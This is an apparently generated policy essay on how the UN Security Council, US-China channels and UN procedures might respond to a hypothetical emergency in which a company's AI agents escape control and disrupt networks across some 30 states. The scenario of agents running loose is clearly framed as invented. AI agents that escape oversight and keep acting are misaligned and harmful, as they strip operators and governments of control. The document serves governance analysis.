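In March 2020 China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was the Council's business, and some member would probably raise the same objection about runaway software. Russia argued in September 2025 that AI as a broad subject did not clearly fall within the Council's mandate, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). China has described ransomware attacks on hospitals as "highly specialized and technical" and suggested discussing them elsewhere.

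The Security Council has already met about a sudden incident involving technology. In September 2024, three days after thousands of pagers began exploding in Lebanon, it held a formal meeting on what the Lebanese government called a large-scale cyberattack by Israel. Algeria requested the meeting under the Council's long-standing Middle East agenda item, so members did not have to agree on a new one. The hypothetical AI emergency would not fit under an existing item, but nine votes would be enough to add one.

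This suggests that members would meet within days and argue about the mandate again when they began drafting. Something similar happened when the Council drafted its first statement specifically about technology, an October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments. According to Security Council Report, earlier drafts apparently included provisions on expert advice and on reporting by the Secretary-General. Members removed these and kept the general language.

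The next dispute in 2020 was about naming Wuhan. In the hypothetical case, the affected states would want to name the company and perhaps its host government, which would object. Council members can still disagree over names when they broadly agree on the subject. Global Issues noted that talks in September 2026 were reportedly tense over references to specific groups in the members' statement on terrorism.

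The legal consequences could also be more serious than in 2020. States have agreed that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. An accident may not count as a wrongful act, and the host government may not know on Monday what the agents are doing, but by Tuesday it does. It would then have reason to resist any sentence that stated when it found out, although this is an inference and no government has had to make the argument.

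Members could avoid naming anyone, as they did in resolution 1368 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The draft could refer to the incident that began on a certain date. Network operators would still need to know which agents to look for, but they could get that from a technical notice, which the Council would not have to vote on.

The deadlock over the WHO has no exact counterpart in AI, because no AI body has the WHO's standing. The closest is the UN's scientific panel on AI. Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). China would probably accept a reference to the panel, since it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The United States might refuse one because it opposes global governance of AI. Both predictions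 are guesses from the two countries' general positions, and what diplomats can accept may change suddenly, as it did in 2020 when a decision in Washington stopped US diplomats from accepting praise for the WHO that they had accepted before.

A less controversial choice would be the UN's directory of contact points for computer security incidents. By January 2026, 121 states had named officials in it for other governments to contact. States agreed on the directory by consensus, and at the meeting on Lebanon, Russia, normally reluctant to discuss such matters in the Council, urged governments to use it. Citing the directory could work much as citing General Assembly resolution 74/270 did in 2020. But the directory only lists contacts, so members would still depend on the company to explain how its agents behaved.

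Sanctions were the main unrelated demand in 2020, and the most likely equivalent in an AI emergency is export controls on advanced chips. A government short of computing power could say it needed chips to defend its networks, as others said in 2020 that sanctions kept medical supplies from them. The United States and China can evidently keep the subjects apart when they want to. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026, and the proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

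MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had recommended this in July, and would also leave out open-source policy and access to American models. Leaving subjects out would be harder in the Council, where thirteen other members could add their own demands.

Finally, all five permanent members would probably want an exemption for military and intelligence systems. Three of them insisted on one for counter-terrorism in 2020, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. They would want much the same wording, so this might be the quickest point to settle. But if the host government later said that the agents came from a defence project, it could withhold the records and still claim to be complying with the resolution. In 2020 members left each government to judge its own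 operations, and there is no obvious reason to expect anything stricter for AI.

The disputes over naming the source and citing an expert body look the most dangerous, because a rival government could gain by using either one to embarrass the host government. The United States and China treated each other this way in 2020.

### Why the comparison may be too optimistic

The obvious problem is speed. Stanciuc reports that the agents in the July breach took roughly 3,500 actions a day. Even if the Council responded within a day, as it did after the attacks of 11 September, agents like these would take thousands of actions before the vote. Not every action does harm, but most containment work would have to start before the Council agreed on anything.

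Members would also lack a clear starting point like the WHO's declaration in 2020, because nobody has comparable authority to declare an AI emergency. In the invented case, the host government might call the incident a technical fault on Monday while other governments were already calling it an attack, and members could spend the first day arguing about which it was.

The host government could also veto the resolution. China was in the same position in 2020, but the Council was asking armed groups and governments to stop fighting, not asking China to end the pandemic. In the invented case, the most important request would go to the host government, which could refuse both to vote for the text and to provide the information.

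Article 27 of the Charter partly addresses this by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a decision under Chapter VI. An affected state could argue that the host government was such a party. But members have rarely applied the rule, and the host government would reply that an accident is a "situation", not a dispute. The rule also does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII.

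### Why it may be too pessimistic

Far fewer people would have to act in the hypothetical AI emergency than in 2020. In resolution 2532, Council members addressed every party to every war, and most of those parties had local reasons to keep fighting. In the AI case, the company, a few cloud providers and about a dozen governments could take most of the necessary action. The host government could order the company to cooperate under its own laws without waiting for the Security Council.

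The host government would often have good reason to ask for help, because it would have lost control of something on its own territory and the agents could disrupt its country's hospitals and banks too. The Council responded quickly in 2001, when a permanent member was the victim. A host government might be both victim and suspect, and the Council has no close precedent for that.

The other Council members might also push harder for a resolution than they did in 2020, when few expected resolution 2532 to change much. If an AI emergency stopped card payments in their own capitals, they would be less willing to let two governments delay a resolution for eleven weeks over a phrase.

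As a rough guess, the Council would adopt a short resolution within a day or two if the host government asked for one, but would take weeks if that government denied responsibility. These estimates are based on the responses in 2001 and 2020, and no AI case supports them. The Council would probably act fastest when the host government was already cooperating, and a resolution would then have less to add.

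### Relying on the United States and China

If the Council is likely to be paralysed, governments could plan to do without it and rely on direct contact between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. This argument combines several sources, but Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have defended its most important part. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, made the case for a bilateral line before Trump and Xi agreed to set one up.

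They argue that fewer parties are easier to coordinate and have fewer competing agendas. They would limit the line to technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by non-state groups, and exclude questions of blame. They would also give it to civilian agencies, because military contacts tend to be cut when relations worsen. The existing lines are too slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two armed forces needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and by then the agents in the hypothetical case would have been loose for two days.

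In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum around such a line. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, settle how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. The forum is modeled on an agreement under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. It would give officials on both sides some practice with the procedures before they had to use them in an emergency.

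The strongest argument for direct contact is that a call in the first hours could prevent a military misunderstanding before the Security Council could adopt a resolution.

However, both governments have a record of not answering. Elmgren and Koh themselves recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline, which was meant for such crises, went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A US-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 also stalled, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials.

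The new channel was still a plan when Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November 2026, more than six weeks after the summit (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Even a good channel would leave out most of the 30 affected states, so it could not organise their response. If the company were British or French, the United States and China might both know little.

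### Keeping the Council out

Russia has argued most clearly that the Council should leave these subjects alone. According to the Stimson Center, it told the September 2025 debate that Council work would duplicate efforts elsewhere in the UN. At an earlier debate on cyber threats, it warned that until states can reliably identify who is behind an incident, a Council discussion may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

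The events of 2020 support that warning quite well. A public argument in the Council could make an accident harder to contain, because a host government facing accusations has more to lose by releasing the company's records. Rule-making by the Council may also be unfair, since most states that would have to follow the rules are not among its fifteen members. Egypt has argued that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on technology, because rules for everyone need a process open to everyone.

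The United States would be no happier with rules from the General Assembly, because it opposes global governance of AI in any forum.

These are good arguments against writing general AI rules in the Council, but they are weaker in an emergency. The Assembly's expert processes on cyber security have produced useful norms, but over decades and mostly by consensus. Council members can also meet without accusing anyone. Russia's 2024 appeal to use the contact directory was a practical suggestion made in the Council.

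Brazil's position is sensible. It does not want governments to treat AI mainly as a security matter, but it accepts that the Council may need to respond to "specific cyber incidents" with real effects on peace. The hypothetical case would become such an incident once one government considered retaliating against another.

### Using the Council afterwards

Another view is that the Council is too slow for the first days of an emergency but could matter later, when governments need legitimacy and binding duties. Goodwin describes it as a "safety net" for cases where other international efforts fail. She was writing about climate change, which other institutions are responsible for addressing first, but the same division of work could suit AI.

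The best precedent is resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September, which obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. After an AI emergency, Council members could oblige all states to make companies report escaped agents, or to give investigators access to servers. Morocco suggested something close to this in September 2025, when it proposed an approach to AI in the hands of non-state groups similar to that of resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from such groups.

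The Council could also be useful against a state that refused to shut down copies of the agents. Under Article 41 of the Charter, it can order the "complete or partial interruption" of means of communication, and some lawyers read this as covering digital networks. On that reading, it could tell states to cut the connections to particular data centres. If one government cut another's connections on its own authority, the target might treat it as an attack. An order that China, Russia and the United States had all supported would be much easier to accept.

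Goodwin doubts that coercive measures can do much about a threat that no state has caused, unless a state is uncooperative or negligent. In the invented case, that state might be the host government, which would veto any measure against itself. The Council could then enforce duties on every country except its five permanent members, the ones most likely to matter, and other governments would notice the exemption.

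In an AI emergency, the Council could also take far longer to act than the 17 days it took to adopt Resolution 1373, when it was united after an attack on a permanent member. By comparison, the Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them fourteen years later, in 2013.

### Agreeing on words and procedures in advance

Security Council Report has the most detailed proposals for preparing for a crisis. It recommended the informal expert group on technology that first met in November 2026, which members could set up without a resolution. It also wants the UN Secretariat to keep an *aide-mémoire*, a collection of wording on technology that members have already accepted. Someone drafting a resolution in a hurry could then reuse that wording instead of writing a new sentence that another member might dislike.

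The organisation would also make more use of informal meetings. Members can raise almost anything under "any other business" in closed consultations, generally without needing consensus. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States used this option in March 2020 to raise a cyberattack on Georgia the previous October. Members can also hold an "informal interactive dialogue", another closed format, to hear directly from the governments involved. In the invented case, the host government could use one to explain what it knew without appearing in public as the accused.

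The 2020 talks are a good argument for such preparation. A diplomat with a list of acceptable phrases might have thought to cite the General Assembly's resolution well before June, which would have given members a way to compromise before their positions hardened.

But the same talks show that old wording does little to bind a government. The United States refused to name the WHO despite the Ebola resolutions. Preparation is likely to help most with disputes that come from haste or ignorance. A government that wants a dispute can reject familiar wording as easily as new wording, though doing so hurts its reputation slightly more.

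Members may also be able to agree in advance only on wording that commits them to very little. In their December 2025 statement on AI, France and three other states urged governments to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". The Stimson Center attributes the careful language to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Similar wording in a crisis resolution would do no harm, but it would not require any specific action, such as switching off a server.

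Even so, this is the most persuasive of the four views, because its proposal is modest and would support the other efforts. An agreed definition of an incident would help both the officials on a US-Chinese hotline and those drafting a resolution.

### Tools that a veto cannot stop

Preparation could also include ways of acting when the Council is divided. One of the tools below is only a proposal, and governments have built only parts of another.

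| Tool | Who can start it | Effect of a veto | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter under Article 99 | Secretary-General | Cannot stop the letter or the meeting, but can stop a resolution | Gives the Secretary-General no power to order anything |
| Emergency session under "Uniting for Peace" | Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members | None | Produces recommendations only |
| Emergency platform | Secretary-General, under the original proposal | None | States have not authorised it |
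| Shared incident report | Company, host government or affected state | None, if governments create it outside the Council | Depends on honest and early reporting |

#### Article 99

Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council's attention "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. The Council's provisional rules of procedure then require its president to call a meeting. Secretaries-General have seldom used the power, partly because it loses force if used often and partly because it can put them in open conflict with a permanent member.

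The Security Council can act very fast when the Secretary-General invokes Article 99. On 13 July 1960 Dag Hammarskjöld asked for an urgent meeting on the Congo, where Belgian troops had intervened after independence. Members met that evening and adopted resolution 143 in the early hours of 14 July, authorising him to provide military assistance. When António Guterres invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023, however, the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution two days later.

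Guterres did not invoke Article 99 of the UN Charter over COVID-19. Doing so might have brought the first meeting forward, but it would not have settled the dispute over how to refer to the WHO. In a hypothetical AI emergency, a letter from the Secretary-General under Article 99 would spare an affected state from having to accuse a permanent member to get a meeting. However, the Secretary-General would need reliable information within hours, and at present most of it would have to come from the AI company and its host government.

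#### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly adopted its "Uniting for Peace" resolution in November 1950, when Soviet vetoes were blocking the Council over Korea. Under it, the Assembly can recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Any nine Council members can make that request, because the vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed.

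The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an example. Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on 25 February 2022. Two days later, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's opposition, with three abstentions. The session opened on 28 February, and on 2 March, five days after the veto, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly had no power to force it to.

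The procedure normally requires a veto, or something close to one, as evidence that the Council has failed because its permanent members disagree. France and Tunisia never called a vote during the 2020 deadlock, so there was no recorded failure to cite in the Assembly. In an AI emergency, sponsors would have to be willing to force a vote within a day or two and lose it.

An Assembly recommendation could still be useful, because many of the states that needed to shut down servers might do so willingly if they knew what to look for. The Assembly can also act quickly without an emergency session, as it did with resolution 74/270 in 2020.

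#### The emergency platform

Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" in 2021, largely in response to poor coordination during the pandemic, and detailed it in a policy brief in March 2023. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to convene governments, UN agencies, companies and others when a crisis hit several regions and sectors at once, without creating a permanent body. His examples of such crises included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so the hypothetical case would have fitted well.

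The platform would have had no power to bind states, and the veto would not have applied to it. But its value depended on starting automatically, without a new negotiation, and governments were unwilling to authorize that. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and in consultation with them. He can still invite governments to a meeting, but there is no agreed procedure for bringing them together.

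Negotiators also removed a separate section on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, from the draft Pact, as Security Council Report notes. The final text kept only a general commitment on the risks of new technology. This suggests that reviving the platform specifically for AI would be difficult, although a serious incident could change that.

#### A shared incident report

A shared incident report would be a standard form that companies and governments could complete quickly and send to everyone who needed it. Several proposals and rules already describe most of its parts. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require an AI company to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The company would briefly describe what led to the incident, its effects and the measures taken so far, and the agency would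 coordinate containment. American nuclear plants must report some events within an hour.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the code also does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An international reporting form would need the same principle, because the 2020 talks became bitter when describing the facts could also mean accusing someone. The form should therefore cover what happened, when, and how to stop it, and leave blame to a later investigation.

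Two days is too long for the hypothetical case, and even 24 hours is rather long. The clock in the 2025 proposal also starts only when the company discovers the incident, and discovery took most of a day in this case. Affected states and companies should therefore also be able to file reports, since victims such as Hugging Face can hold much of the evidence.

A report also needs a competent recipient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have clear arrangements between agencies, and have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in China and the United States. Governments could send a common form through the existing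 contact directory, although more than 70 UN members had not named a contact by January 2026.

No veto could block such a system if governments built it outside the Council, but the host government could still report late or leave out important details. Shared reporting is still probably the most useful of these tools for the first day. If affected states had the agents' technical signatures by Monday night, many could begin removing the agents without waiting for a resolution. The Council could then start with the narrower task of dealing with any government that refused to help.
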